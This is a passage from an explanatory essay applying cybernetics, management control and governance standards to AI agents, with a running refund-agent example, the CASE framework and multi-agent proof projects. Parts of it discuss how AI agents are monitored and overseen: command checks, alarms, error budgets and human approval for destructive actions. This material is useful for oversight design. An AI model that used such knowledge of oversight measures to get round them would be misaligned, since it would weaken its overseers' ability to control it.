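- The controller makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, and the controller has to keep the early part until it decides.
- It keeps as little as it can without making its decisions worse.
- The later information can pose so many different problems that any difference in the probabilities would change the best response to at least one of them.

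It is reasonable to call such a note a model. The theorem's conditions are demanding, though, and no one has shown that a real AI agent decides perfectly or stores only the minimum information. A reader suggested that neural networks trained on many complex tasks should develop models for roughly this reason. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that applying the theorem to any particular network would take careful work. The theorem gives researchers a good reason to look for models inside AI systems, but it is weaker evidence that those models exist.

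Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a different definition. They call a controller good if it and its surroundings have some set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once they are in it. The controller doesn't have to be optimal.

Suppose the retailer wants no order refunded twice, and the refund agent keeps a record for each order. If the record is "unpaid", the agent orders the refund and changes the record to "paid". If it is "paid", the agent does nothing. The required set contains two joint states: the record is "unpaid" and the bank has not paid, or the record is "paid" and the bank has paid once. In both states the record matches what the bank has done, so an observer can treat it as the agent's belief about the bank, and this belief changes as a sensible person's would. If a fault resets the record to "unpaid" after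 the bank has paid, the joint state is outside the required set, the belief is false, and the agent orders a second refund.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good controller in this way. They stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the controller, and that another observer might attribute different ones. They also admit that the interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without ever changing its own state, so the "belief" attributed to it never changes either. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem meant that designers should always start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion, and the doorstop example is enough to refute it.

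### The internal model principle

Designers can get more definite guidance from the internal model principle, a related result in control engineering that Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a controller must completely cancel a lasting disturbance, even when the system differs slightly from the designer's figures, it must contain something that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance.

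The weekly refund corrections show why. With a gain of 0.3, fraudsters who pushed the average refund up by $1 a week left a permanent error of $3.33. Suppose the manager has fresh figures and also keeps a running tally, z. Each week the manager adds a tenth of the error to the tally, and corrects the agent by the tally as well as by the usual amount. If x is the error, then

x′ = x − 0.3x − z + 1

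z′ = z + 0.1x.

The tally stops changing only when the error is zero, and the loop does settle at that point, with the tally equal to 1. The tally then matches the fraudsters' push and, like the push, stays constant. Unlike a fixed forecast, the tally would adjust if the push grew to a new steady level. If the push rose and fell with the seasons, however, the controller would need a part that could rise and fall in the same rhythm.

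The principle also implies that when a disturbance follows a fixed pattern, a controller that responds only to errors can use the early ones to cancel the rest of the disturbance. Conant and Ashby thought such a controller could never remove all variation, because an error has to happen before the controller can act. They contrasted it with a cow in a stream of icy air, whose brain temperature rises without falling first because its skin has already sensed the cold. They were right about disturbances that remain unpredictable.

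The "internal model" here is a single number, the tally, and contains nothing about who is cheating or how. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that systems without one qualify. He does not think either result is evidence that an agent needs an internal model of the world. That seems right about the world models people usually have in mind. Engineers can still use the principle to see that a controller that keeps missing its target by the same amount needs a tally like this one.

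### Agent cybernetics

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose cybernetics as the missing science of AI agents built on language models. They say engineers build these agents by trial and error, without a theory of when an agent will stay on its task. They turn each of six ideas from cybernetics into a design principle and apply the principles to agents that write code, operate computers and do research.

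The ideas differ greatly in how much mathematics supports them.

| Idea | What the mathematics supports | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A loop with a suitable gain and delay reduces errors | Make a coding agent diagnose a failed test before it edits again |
| Requisite variety | Ashby's limit, when his rule about columns holds | Give agents more tools and richer memories |
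| Homeostasis (keeping vital variables within bounds) | A definition, with no theorem about language models | Restate the task every 20 to 50 steps so that the agent doesn't drift from it |
| Black box | Tests of inputs and outputs reveal behaviour, but not a unique mechanism | Probe an unfamiliar system before changing it |
| Second-order cybernetics (control of the controller) | A notation, with no theorem | Have the agent monitor its own reasoning for loops |
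| Channel capacity | Limits on what a controller can do with the information it receives | Keep short summaries instead of full logs |

The paper overstates even Ashby's law, which is a theorem. It omits the rule about columns and says that complete control requires the controller to have at least as much variety as its environment. The hold button is a counterexample, because one response covers every claim. For agents, Wang and colleagues require both the range of actions and the range of internal states to match the variety of the environment. A customer can word a complaint about a cracked lamp in millions of ways. A refund agent can give many of them the same response, because it needs only to make the distinctions that affect the right decision.

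Their treatment of information has a similar gap. They say that the entropy of a controlled system's output can't fall below the entropy of the environment minus the channel capacity. This omits the reduction a controller can achieve without making any observations, which Touchette and Lloyd include. They then apply the limit to the agent's own decisions, where it fails because an agent that pays every claim has no uncertainty in its decisions, however little it knows.

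They also write that a rich enough history of inputs and outputs can replace knowledge of a system's structure, provided the tests are well designed. Ashby was more careful, pointing out that an unlimited number of different relay circuits conduct electricity under exactly the same conditions, so no test of their behaviour can reveal which circuit is in the box. For many purposes that doesn't matter, but it does if the hidden part may affect something later, as with the overspend that a retailer couldn't detect by measuring only the agent's generosity.

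Several of the recommendations are sensible without the theorems. Wang and colleagues recommend sorting an agent's commands into read-only, reversible and destructive ones, and requiring human approval for the destructive ones however confident the agent is. This is good advice for refunds, since a bank transfer may be impossible to recall. The harm a permanent mistake can do is enough to justify it without Ashby's law.

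Wang and colleagues argue that cybernetics explains why existing practices work and shows which ones are missing, which is their answer to the expected objection that none of this is new. They think the most neglected practice is a simple statistical check on an agent's recent actions. Coding agents repeat the same failed edit, and computer-using agents keep clicking a button that does nothing. A program that counted repeated actions would need few resources and no change to the AI model.

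Researchers could test this prediction by running the same agents with and without the check. The paper supports it with examples of failures but does not make this comparison.

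## Management as control inside an organisation

A manager controls people who have aims of their own and who interpret the objective as well as carry it out. Unlike a furnace controlled by a thermostat, the staff of a refund department care what their manager asks for, because it affects their pay and workload. They also have to decide what an instruction such as "be generous with loyal customers" means when a particular customer writes in.

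### Anthony's management control

The standard account comes from Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School. *Framework for Analysis* (Anthony, 1964) starts with an analogy from surgery. Surgeons can test some techniques on dogs because dogs and humans are both mammals, but conditioned reflexes explain much more of a dog's behaviour than of a person's. Anthony thought companies made expensive mistakes by applying the rules of one kind of control to another, and he separated three kinds of process.

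| Process | Definition | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | Deciding on changes in objectives, in the resources for attaining them, and in the policies for using those resources | Deciding to refund cracked lamps without asking for them back |
| Management control | Making sure that the organisation obtains resources and uses them effectively and efficiently to accomplish its objectives | Setting the refund department's budget and reviewing its results every month |
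| Technical control | Making sure that resources are used efficiently where someone can roughly calculate the best relation between resources and results | Calculating how many replacement lamps to keep in stock |

Arae (2020) explains that Anthony's 1965 book renamed the third process operational control, and that the scheme replaced an older division of management into planning and control. According to Takaichi, by 2001 Anthony's textbook had widened management control to include strategic planning and some of the work of lower managers, leaving "strategy formulation" above it and "task control" below.

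Technical control is the closest of the three to engineering. In management control, by contrast, the figures are meant to influence the people who read them. An estimate in a strategic plan should be the most reasonable guess available, but with a budget, Anthony wrote, a company also has to decide how tight to make it. A target that only an outstanding manager can meet may frustrate the others, while an easy one may make managers complacent. This problem doesn't arise with a thermostat, because a furnace that can't reach the set temperature keeps running, whereas people with an impossible target may give up or falsify the figures.

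Anthony used the term "goal congruence" for a system that encourages managers to act in the company's interest. Suppose a retailer's head of customer service earns a bonus for reducing refunds. Refusing a valid claim for a $40 lamp improves the department's figures by $40, but if the customer then shops elsewhere and the retailer loses $60 of future profit, the retailer is $20 worse off. The same conflict can arise when an AI agent handles refunds, because the person who writes its instructions may earn such a bonus even though the agent does not.

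But goal congruence doesn't protect the customer. If the customer was never going to buy again, refusing the claim benefits both the department and the company.

Anthony called management control "applied social psychology" because so much of it consists of communicating, persuading, inspiring and criticising. Child's management textbook *Organization* puts more emphasis on power. It defines control as a process by which "management or other groups" start and regulate activities so that the results match their goals and expectations. By this definition, reviewers who agree among themselves to check no more than 30 claims an hour are also exercising control. Child objects to treating control as a purely technical matter of accounting and feedback, because he thinks this makes people less sensitive to what control involves.

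### Two meanings of "control" in technical standards

Engineers and managers often use "control" differently. The ISO/IEC standard on controllable AI notes that a report on the functional safety of AI uses the word in two senses: controlling equipment, which means acting on a machine, and controlling risk, which is the management task of repeatedly assessing and reducing risk.

A button that puts a refund on hold is a control in the equipment sense. A rule that every new reviewer must take a course on fraud is a control in the risk sense, because it should make wrong payments less likely. The rule doesn't act on a machine, and it may not be part of a feedback loop, since the retailer can require the course without measuring whether it helps.

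This matters when a company counts its controls. A retailer might have 40 policies, courses and signatures but no way to stop its AI agent on a Saturday night. Another might have a good off switch but no rule about who may use it. ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so another policy wouldn't solve the first retailer's problem.

### Beer's viable system model

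Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had worked in the steel industry, tried to describe a whole organisation in cybernetic terms. He based his viable system model, set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), on the human nervous system. Beer held that every viable organisation, meaning one able to maintain a separate existence, performs five functions, numbered 1 to 5, with an audit function attached to the third.

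The table applies them to a department that runs 20 refund agents.

| Function | What it does | In the refund department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operations | Does the work that the organisation exists to do | Teams of agents for lamps, furniture and clothes, each with a human leader |
| 2. Coordination | Keeps the operations from disrupting one another | A shared register of claims and common rules for passing them on |
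| 3. Internal management | Divides money and staff among the operations and holds them to agreed results | An operations manager |
| 3*. Audit | Examines the operations directly, without relying on their reports | Staff who investigate refunds chosen at random |
| 4. Intelligence | Watches the outside world and prepares for the future | Analysts who follow new frauds and test new AI models |
| 5. Policy | Decides what the organisation is for and settles conflicts between present and future needs | The head of customer service, within limits set by the board |

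A department may need coordination even when every agent works properly, so the need is easy to overlook. Suppose overloaded agents pass claims to whichever agent has the shortest queue, but the queue figures are ten minutes old. They all choose the same agent and send it too many claims, then ten minutes later they all choose another. Each agent follows a sensible rule, but the queues swing as the average refund did when the manager worked from old figures. A program that assigned each claim once, and kept count of what it had just assigned, would stop the swings.

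Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents may combine into failures of the whole group. The researchers also found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy.

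The intelligence and policy functions are the parts of the model least like a thermostat. The Cybernetics Society says companies need a way to navigate into the future as well as regulate what they do now. These needs compete for money, and the policy function has to choose between them. For example, the operations manager may want more reviewers this month, while the analysts want to test a new model that could make some of the reviewers unnecessary next year.

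Beer also added an alarm channel, which he called "algedonic" from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It sends warnings directly to top managers so that the managers in between can't soften them or hold them back. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends the same device for companies with many AI agents, with severe alerts that page the responsible executive directly.

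Such alarms have to be rare. Suppose each of the 20 agents has its own alarm for an unusual burst of payments, and chance alone sets it off in one of every 1,000 ten-minute periods. There are 144 such periods in a day, so the executive gets about three false alarms a day and will probably start ignoring them. A single alarm on the department's total payments, with the same false-alarm rate, would go off by mistake about once a week, but it might miss one agent that had gone badly wrong.

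Beer's final idea was recursion. He held that every viable part of an organisation contains the same five functions, so the structure repeats at each level. The lamp team has its own operations and coordination, and a leader who sets its priorities. The retailer treats the whole refund department as one of its operations. If a supplier changes its packaging and lamps start arriving broken in a new way, the lamp team can adjust its agents' instructions without asking head office. The repetition reasonably stops at the team, because an individual refund agent doesn't set its own policy or keep itself in existence.

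The model is a useful checklist, but it is hard to refute as a theory because an analyst can nearly always find a weak function in a failed company, and can find somebody performing each function in a successful one. A proper test would have to assess the functions first and then see which companies survived.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

The best-known trial of Beer's ideas began in July 1971, when Fernando Flores of Chile's state development corporation wrote to him. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising firms quickly and needed a way to manage them. Beer and a Chilean team designed a system called Cybersyn, with four parts:

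- A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over wires, connected factories with Santiago.
- A set of computer programs called Cyberstride compared figures from the factories with what past figures would predict and flagged unusual changes. A factory had a fixed time to solve a problem before the warning went to the next level up.
- A simulation of the Chilean economy was meant to let planners try out policies.
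- An operations room with seven swivel chairs and wall displays was meant to let officials discuss the results and decide what to do.

The telex network was the part that proved useful in a crisis. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telexes to find out which roads were open and where it could get trucks, fuel and raw materials. Staff handled up to 2,000 messages a day. According to one official, the network helped the government move supplies with about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike.

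This is reasonable evidence that fast communication helped, but poor evidence for the viable system model. People read the messages and made the decisions, and a government with no interest in cybernetics could have used telexes the same way. Nobody knows how the government would have managed without them. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, so its end can't be credited to the network.

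The full system never ran the economy. According to the historian Eden Medina, by May 1973 the system included, to some degree, about a quarter of the nationalised firms, which earned about half of that sector's revenue. The team built a prototype of the operations room, but officials never used it to manage industry. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so nobody found out whether the finished system would have worked.

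The trial also left open whether Cybersyn would have made factories freer or more tightly controlled. Beer wanted factories to solve their own problems and call on higher levels only when they failed. But the network that carried their warnings could also carry orders back to them, and during the strike the government used it to direct supplies from the centre.

### Where the thermostat model fails

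A few years later, in *The Poverty of Management Control Philosophy* (1978), the Dutch organisational psychologist Geert Hofstede argued that many companies and governments had taken the comparison with machines too far. He blamed cybernetic thinking for the poor performance of many management control systems. A thermostat works because somebody has set a standard, a thermometer can measure the result, and a furnace can correct the error. But a manager may have an unclear goal, no good way to measure results, or no known way to improve them.

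Hofstede recommended replacing the thermostat with a "homeostatic" model for routine, industrial kinds of work, in which the work regulates itself as a living cell does. For other work he recommended a political model, in which people with different interests have to reach an agreement. He thought two popular methods were bound to fail in non-routine work. One was the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, which US government departments had used to tie spending to the results of programmes. The other was management by objectives, in which managers and their subordinates agree on targets and later compare them with results.

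Hofstede (1981), in *Management Control of Public and Not-for-Profit Activities*, made the distinction more precise. He asked whether an activity's objectives are unambiguous, whether its outputs are measurable, whether managers know what effect their interventions will have, and whether the activity repeats. From the answers he derived six types of control, and the refund department needs each of them for some part of its work.

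| Type | When it applies | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The answer to all four questions is yes | Settling claims within two days |
| Expert | The activity doesn't repeat, but specialists know what will work | Moving the records to a new payment system |
| Trial and error | The effects are unknown, but the activity repeats | Rewording the agents' instructions to reduce false claims |
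| Intuitive | The effects are unknown and the activity doesn't repeat | Regaining customers' trust after a scandal |
| Judgemental | The objective is clear, but nobody can measure the output | Making sure that agents treat distressed customers kindly |
| Political | People disagree about the objective | Deciding how long honest customers should wait so that the shop can catch more fraud |

In this later paper, Hofstede accepted that cybernetic models could represent the first three types. The other three required more complex and less deterministic models.

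Defenders of cybernetics can reply that a thermostat doesn't represent the whole field well. In *Automation or Autonomy in Organizational Design*, Faucheux and Makridakis made a complaint similar to Hofstede's at about the same time, but about input/output models, which they considered useful mainly for the simple, static systems of engineering. Beer's model includes a policy function that can change the goal, which answers the charge that cybernetics has no place for disputed goals. But the model doesn't specify how the people in that function should settle a dispute or whose interests should count, the part Hofstede called political.

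Another reply to Hofstede is that Anthony had already separated technical control from management control. Anthony restricted technical control to activities where someone can calculate roughly the best use of resources, and wrote that managers have to rely on judgement elsewhere. Hofstede's objection is therefore stronger against designers who copy thermostats than against Anthony. But Anthony also wrote that management control takes the organisation's objectives more or less as given, so his account gives little help to a department whose staff disagree about them.

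When the real result is hard to measure, a manager can also measure a substitute, such as open complaints in place of unfair decisions. This works until someone makes the substitute the target, as the second lamp shop did when it closed every complaint and kept $28,000 it owed to customers.

Hofstede was right about what feedback needs, but "bound to fail" is too strong. Feedback can help only after a department has done the political work of agreeing on a measurable goal, but a department that disagrees about its goals in January may have done that by March.

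### Plan, do, check, act

*ISO/IEC 42001*, published in December 2023, shows how much of the feedback model survives in present practice. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation manages its work with AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The standard follows a four-step cycle that is common in quality management:

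1. **Plan.** The retailer adopts an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses the risks and the effects on people, and chooses measures to deal with them.
2. **Do.** It runs the refund agents under those measures.
3. **Check.** It monitors the results, carries out internal audits and has senior managers review the system.
4. **Act.** It corrects whatever failed to meet the requirements and improves the system.

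This is a slow feedback loop, and its "controls" are mostly controls in the risk sense. If the retailer audits once a year, a fault that appears the day after an audit may last a year unless something else catches it. The cycle is less suited to stopping a payment than to finding out why nobody had authority to press the hold button on Saturday and changing that.

A certificate is evidence that the retailer has a system for setting objectives and checking whether it meets them, so it also reveals less about the agents than a customer might think. An honest assessment of effects on people would reveal the second shop's 700 unpaid customers, but the organisation still chooses most of its own objectives.

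### The CASE framework

Telukunta and colleagues argue that companies apply methods designed for predictable software to AI agents, whose behaviour nobody can list in advance. Their proposal, CASE, assigns a different discipline to each of four scales.

| Scale | Discipline | Typical failure | Example measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory | The agent drifts from its task | Return a blocked action to the agent's planning so that it can revise the plan |
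| Interacting agents | The study of complex adaptive systems, whose group behaviour arises from many local interactions | An error spreads from agent to agent | Label shared notes with their source and an expiry date |
| People and agents | Cybernetics | People can't keep up, so their approval becomes a formality | Send reviewers the agent's intention, how far it departed from it and a proposed remedy |
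| All the company's agents | Engineering operations | Quality falls without anyone noticing | Make it possible to restore the previous instructions and policies together |

Some of the framework's mathematics is easy to apply. Let k be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure then leads, on average, to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

failures, as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. At k = 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Suppose a refund agent wrongly records in a shared file that a certain courier breaks every lamp. Other agents approve claims because of the note and add notes of their own. An expiry date limits how many agents rely on the mistake, which lowers k.

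The framework also uses feedback to adjust how freely an agent can act. If the department accepts errors in 0.5% of its decisions and makes 10,000 decisions a week, it has a weekly "error budget" of 50. As the agents use up the budget, the department sends more cases to people. When they have used little of it, they may do more alone. But the errors are hard to count, because random checks of 500 claims may find only one or two of the 50. If the department counts only those, it will think almost the whole budget is left and give the agents more freedom, when they have already used it all.

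Telukunta and colleagues also describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox". A company that makes it very easy to launch agents will have more of them to oversee, and the possible interactions grow faster than the number of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and 200 agents form 19,900. Oversight therefore has to expand with deployment. Their formula for sufficient oversight is based on requisite variety, and it can overestimate how much is needed, because one response may deal with many different errors. They concede that its main quantities are hard to estimate in a working company.

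To test the framework, they carried out three studies of public evidence:

- In 62 reported failures of AI agents, 52 began at the level of the single agent, but 51 involved more than one of the four scales. An AI model classified the failures twice using different prompts, a second company's model classified them again, and the first author settled disagreements.
- Of 22 software tools for running agents, none fully covered the interactions between agents, and only three covered them partly.
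- All 35 company deployments fell into the lowest of the framework's five levels. None gave public evidence of any measure for managing interactions.

Two of their predictions were wrong. They expected a substantial share of failures to begin with interactions or human oversight, but only 9 of the 62 did. They also expected oversight to be the weakest area in most companies, but it was the management of interactions. The first result is partly due to their method, because they assigned each failure to the first scale at which a working safeguard could have stopped it.

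The uniform result for the 35 deployments owes something to the scoring formula:

score = 0.6 × weakest area + 0.4 × average of all four.

The most common set of scores was 0.25 in three areas and zero for interactions, which gives an overall score of 0.075. A company needs an overall score of 0.25 to leave the bottom level, so one with zero for interactions would have to average more than 0.83 in the other three areas. The studies also counted a measure as absent if a company hadn't published evidence of it, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

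The finding about tools is more persuasive, because vendors want to advertise what their products do. But none of the studies tests whether CASE works. That would require comparing failures at companies that adopted it with failures at similar companies that didn't. Telukunta and colleagues draw on their own experience of running agents at large companies, and they acknowledge that this shows the approach is feasible, not that it works generally.

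### One person directing many agents

Some people already direct more agents than they could watch. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says that on some days he manages tens of thousands of agents at once. With 10,000 agents, he would have less than three seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Managing them must therefore mostly mean setting goals and arranging how the work gets checked.

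A well-documented example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the AI as working largely autonomously for 11 days and writing 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), one researcher directed dozens of agents. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so any agent could look up which pieces were ready for work.

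Reading 13 million lines at one per second would take a person 150 days without sleep. The researcher could direct the project because Lean did the checking.

For the November report, Anthropic repeated the task with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher steering the work. One agent led and 999 helped. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as much generated text and a proof one-seventh as long. The arrangement fits Beer's functions fairly well:

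- The helpers carried out the operations.
- A shared database, in which agents claimed tasks and left notes, provided coordination.
- The lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts, as an internal manager would.
- A program graded every proof that the agents submitted, and a separate monitor reviewed their actions.
- People set the policy by choosing the theorem and 59 intermediate statements, and by deciding what the agents could use.

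The team needed little information from outside, since the theorem wasn't going to change, but it did need computing resources. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out, so each of the 1,000 agents got its own small virtual machine. Every agent worked without internet access, and a program checked each command before it ran.

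The second team used a newer model and started with 47 results that the first team had already proved, so the improvement over September doesn't show that an AI lead manages better than a person. Martin calls the run a toy experiment.

Proving the theorem in Lean was also close to the best case for managing by feedback. By Hofstede's criteria, the objective was unambiguous and a computer could measure the output. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people as setting the strategy while its AI executes the work, and a theorem stated in Lean leaves the AI little to interpret. An instruction such as "Pay every valid claim" leaves more. If the retailer put 1,000 agents on refunds, the agents would have to decide which claims were valid, and no program could check their decisions as Lean checked the proof.

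## Governance as setting goals and answering for them

An instruction to pay every valid claim doesn't specify what makes a claim valid or who answers to customers when the refund agent makes a mistake. International standards make a company's board responsible for both and call this governance. A rival definition limits the term to arrangements among equals, which excludes a board giving orders.

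### What boards do and what managers do

ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) is a guide to AI for "governing bodies", such as boards of directors. The governing body sets the organisation's purpose and approves the strategies for achieving it. Managers turn these into objectives and choose the tools, including AI systems. At the retailer, managers would decide which AI model to buy.

The governing body also remains accountable for everything the organisation does, and it can't delegate this accountability. Suppose the board leaves refunds to the chief executive, who gives them to the head of customer service, who gives the ordinary claims to the agent. If the agent wrongly refuses 700 customers, the board still has to answer for it. ISO/IEC tell boards to take responsibility for the use of AI instead of attributing it to the AI system, and warn them against crediting the system with human traits such as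 judging or moralising.

It is less clear whom the board has to answer to. ISO/IEC allow for a governing body to hold itself to account or for stakeholders to hold it to account, but these are very different. Shareholders can vote directors out, but the 700 customers have lost $40 each and probably don't know about one another, so the board is accountable to them in practice only if they can make it respond.

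In the introduction, ISO/IEC add in brackets that governance is "done by humans". They give no reason there, but a later passage suggests one: members of a governing body can face a penalty, removal from office or legal action. The retailer can switch its agent off, but it is hard to see how that would penalise the agent. The wording of related standards doesn't settle whether governance must be done by humans. According to NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, ISO 37000 (2021) defines good governance as a "human-based system" for directing and overseeing an organisation and holding it accountable for its purpose. ISO's *Defining good governance* gives nearly the same definition without "human-based".

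The division between purposes and tools is also blurred, because what looks like a choice of tool can change what the board has to answer for. ISO/IEC want boards to give particular attention to an AI system's move from presenting options to carrying them out. A manager might make that change in a minute, by letting an agent pay the refunds it used to recommend to a clerk.

COBIT 2019, a framework for running information technology, similarly sorts 40 objectives into one governance domain and four management domains. Its publisher, ISACA, is a professional association for people who audit and govern such technology.

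| Level | Domain | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Evaluate, Direct and Monitor | The board weighs honest customers' interests against losses to fraud, sets a limit on wrong refusals and reviews the results |
| Management | Align, Plan and Organize | Managers draw up a budget and a staffing plan |
| Management | Build, Acquire and Implement | They buy the agent and test it |
| Management | Deliver, Service and Support | They run it and deal with faults |
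| Management | Monitor, Evaluate and Assess | They compare its error rate with the plan |

Boards and managers both monitor and evaluate, but in practice they differ in what they can change after looking at the figures. First Reference's *The ISACA has traded in COBIT 5 for COBIT 2019* explains that the board has to see that performance matches the direction it has set, while managers plan, build, run and monitor in line with that direction. If there are too many wrong refusals, for example, a manager can add reviewers, while the board can also decide that its limit on them was wrong.

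Job titles don't separate the two either. ANSI's article *ISO/IEC 38500:2024*, on the parent standard for governing information technology, notes that the standard mainly addresses the governing body but recognises that governance occurs throughout an organisation. A team leader who rules that the agent must never refuse a claim involving an injury is governing in a small way, as long as someone gave them the right to make such rules.

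### Governance without anyone in charge

In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013), the computer scientist Munindar Singh defined governance as "how autonomous entities administer themselves". Management, by contrast, presumes a superior and a subordinate in his view.

Singh had been working on the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $400 million project designed to last 30 years, in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and sensors. The consortium would not own most of the instruments, and no laboratory could give orders to another. People arranged such sharing "by phone call", which he thought could not work for thousands of participants and tens of thousands of instruments. He proposed writing the rules in a form that each participant's software agent could check.

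His rules, which he calls norms, each have five parts. A norm applies to one party (the subject) in relation to another (the object), within some organisation (the context). It also has a condition p and a result q. Norms come in five kinds, and simple logic determines when somebody has broken one.

| Norm | Meaning | Broken when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | If p, the subject will bring about q | p is true and q is false | A borrower must return an instrument within an hour of a request |
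| Authorisation | If p, the subject may bring about q | q is true and p is false | A colleague may use an instrument from 7 to 9 p.m. |
| Prohibition | If p, the subject must not bring about q | p and q are both true | A borrower must not change an instrument's firmware |
| Sanction | If p, the object would punish the subject by q | Never | The consortium would expel a member who leaks data |
| Power | If p, the subject can bring about q by declaring it | p is true and the attempt fails | An owner can add an instrument to the shared pool |

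Singh's distinction between power and authorisation helps with a problem from the refund example. A system administrator at the consortium can admit new members by creating accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates an account anyway, it works, though the consortium may later cancel it and punish the administrator. Similarly, a finance manager with the right password has the power to change the refund agent's target, whether or not anybody authorised the change. The computer can check the password, but it can check the authorisation only if somebody has already decided who may change the target and recorded that decision.

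The scheme also allows mercy, since failing to carry out a sanction doesn't count as breaking a norm. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher discovers a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and tells the press, breaking an agreement not to publish alone. The consortium waives the sanction because the warning protected public health. Software that made the breach impossible would also have blocked the warning. Singh uses such software for actions inside the system, such as operating an instrument, but relies on prohibitions backed by sanctions for actions outside it, such as talking to a journalist.

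### Cases that divide the two definitions

When the retailer's board tells the chief executive to pay all valid refunds, the standards bodies would call this governance, because the board is setting a purpose and will hold the chief executive accountable for achieving it. Singh would call it management, because the board is the chief executive's superior.

The classifications are reversed when two firms trade. Suppose the retailer's agent agrees to sell returned lamps to a repair company's agent for $9 each, and the buyer may reject any batch in which more than a tenth of the lamps are beyond repair. For Singh this is governance, because neither firm can command the other. ISO/IEC 38507 and COBIT would class it as management, because each agent is carrying out its own managers' plans. Under those standards, each board can be made to answer for its own agent, but the two firms have no governing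 body in common. If the buyer's agent starts rejecting good batches, Singh's norms are more help, because they specify what each side owes the other and where it can complain.

However, firms that are formally equal may have unequal power. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) bases governance on consent, which is valid only if, among other conditions, nobody coerces the consenting party and the other party does not subjugate it. If the repair company gets 90% of its lamps from this retailer and has to accept whatever terms the retailer offers, their relationship is closer to that of a superior and a subordinate. Anyone applying Singh's definition therefore has to check the balance of power first, and the contract alone may not show it.

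Singh's own example, the ocean consortium, contains both kinds of relation. Two laboratories, at Chesapeake Bay and Monterey Bay, govern their sharing of instruments as equals. The terms change only if both agree, and either may leave. But the consortium also looks much like a superior, because it can judge its members and expel them. Singh calls it an "overarching authority". If a Monterey researcher misuses a Chesapeake instrument, the owner's complaint goes through the consortium to Monterey, which may punish its researcher or else risk expulsion.

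Singh could answer that the members accepted these rules when they joined, but he also discusses an objection to that answer, which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin raised against John Locke. Locke based government on consent but counted anyone who lived in a country as consenting, so people who had never agreed to anything came under the same rules as those who had. A laboratory can stay out of the consortium more easily than a citizen can leave a country, but it may have little choice if everyone else in its field shares data there.

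The standards sort decisions by task, and Singh sorts them by the relation between the parties. The two can vary independently.

| Task | One party can command the other | Neither can command the other |
|---|---|---|
| Setting purposes and limits | A board tells its chief executive what refunds are for | Two laboratories agree what their shared instruments are for |
| Carrying them out | A department head assigns claims to agents | Two firms' agents arrange a delivery |

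The standards bodies use "governance" for everything in the top row, while Singh uses it for everything in the right-hand column. They agree about the laboratories and the department head but disagree about the other two cases.

Sorting by task is more useful inside the retailer. Nearly everyone there has a boss, so Singh's definition would put paying a claim and deciding what counts as a claim in the same category. Sorting by relation is more useful when agents from different firms deal with one another and no single board can set the rules.

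### When the target is wrong

A board that sets a direction, checks the results and changes the direction is also running a feedback loop. Unlike the refund loop, it can correct the direction itself.

The retailer's earlier target of $20 per claim was right when half of its 1,000 weekly claims for $40 lamps were valid. Suppose the supplier switches to cheaper packaging, more lamps break, and 700 of the 1,000 claims are valid. Paying all the valid claims and no others would cost an average of $28 per claim received. In the weekly correction, the manager treats the extra $8 as overpayment and tightens the agent's instructions until it pays only 500 claims. At least 200 people with broken lamps get nothing, and the retailer keeps $8,000 a week that it owes them. Fresher figures or a better gain would only make this happen sooner, because the loop is working properly but has the wrong target.

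Ashby built a machine with a second loop for this kind of trouble. His homeostat of 1948, which he described in *Design for a Brain* (1952), had four units, each with a magnet that swung in response to electric currents from the others. If the connections were suitable, ordinary feedback brought the magnets back to the centre after a push. If a magnet stayed too far out, a stepping switch moved that unit to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had picked at random, and kept switching until the magnets settled. The machine could therefore find a workable arrangement that nobody had specified. Ashby called such a system ultrastable, and he called the quantities that have to stay within limits, such as an animal's body temperature, its essential variables.

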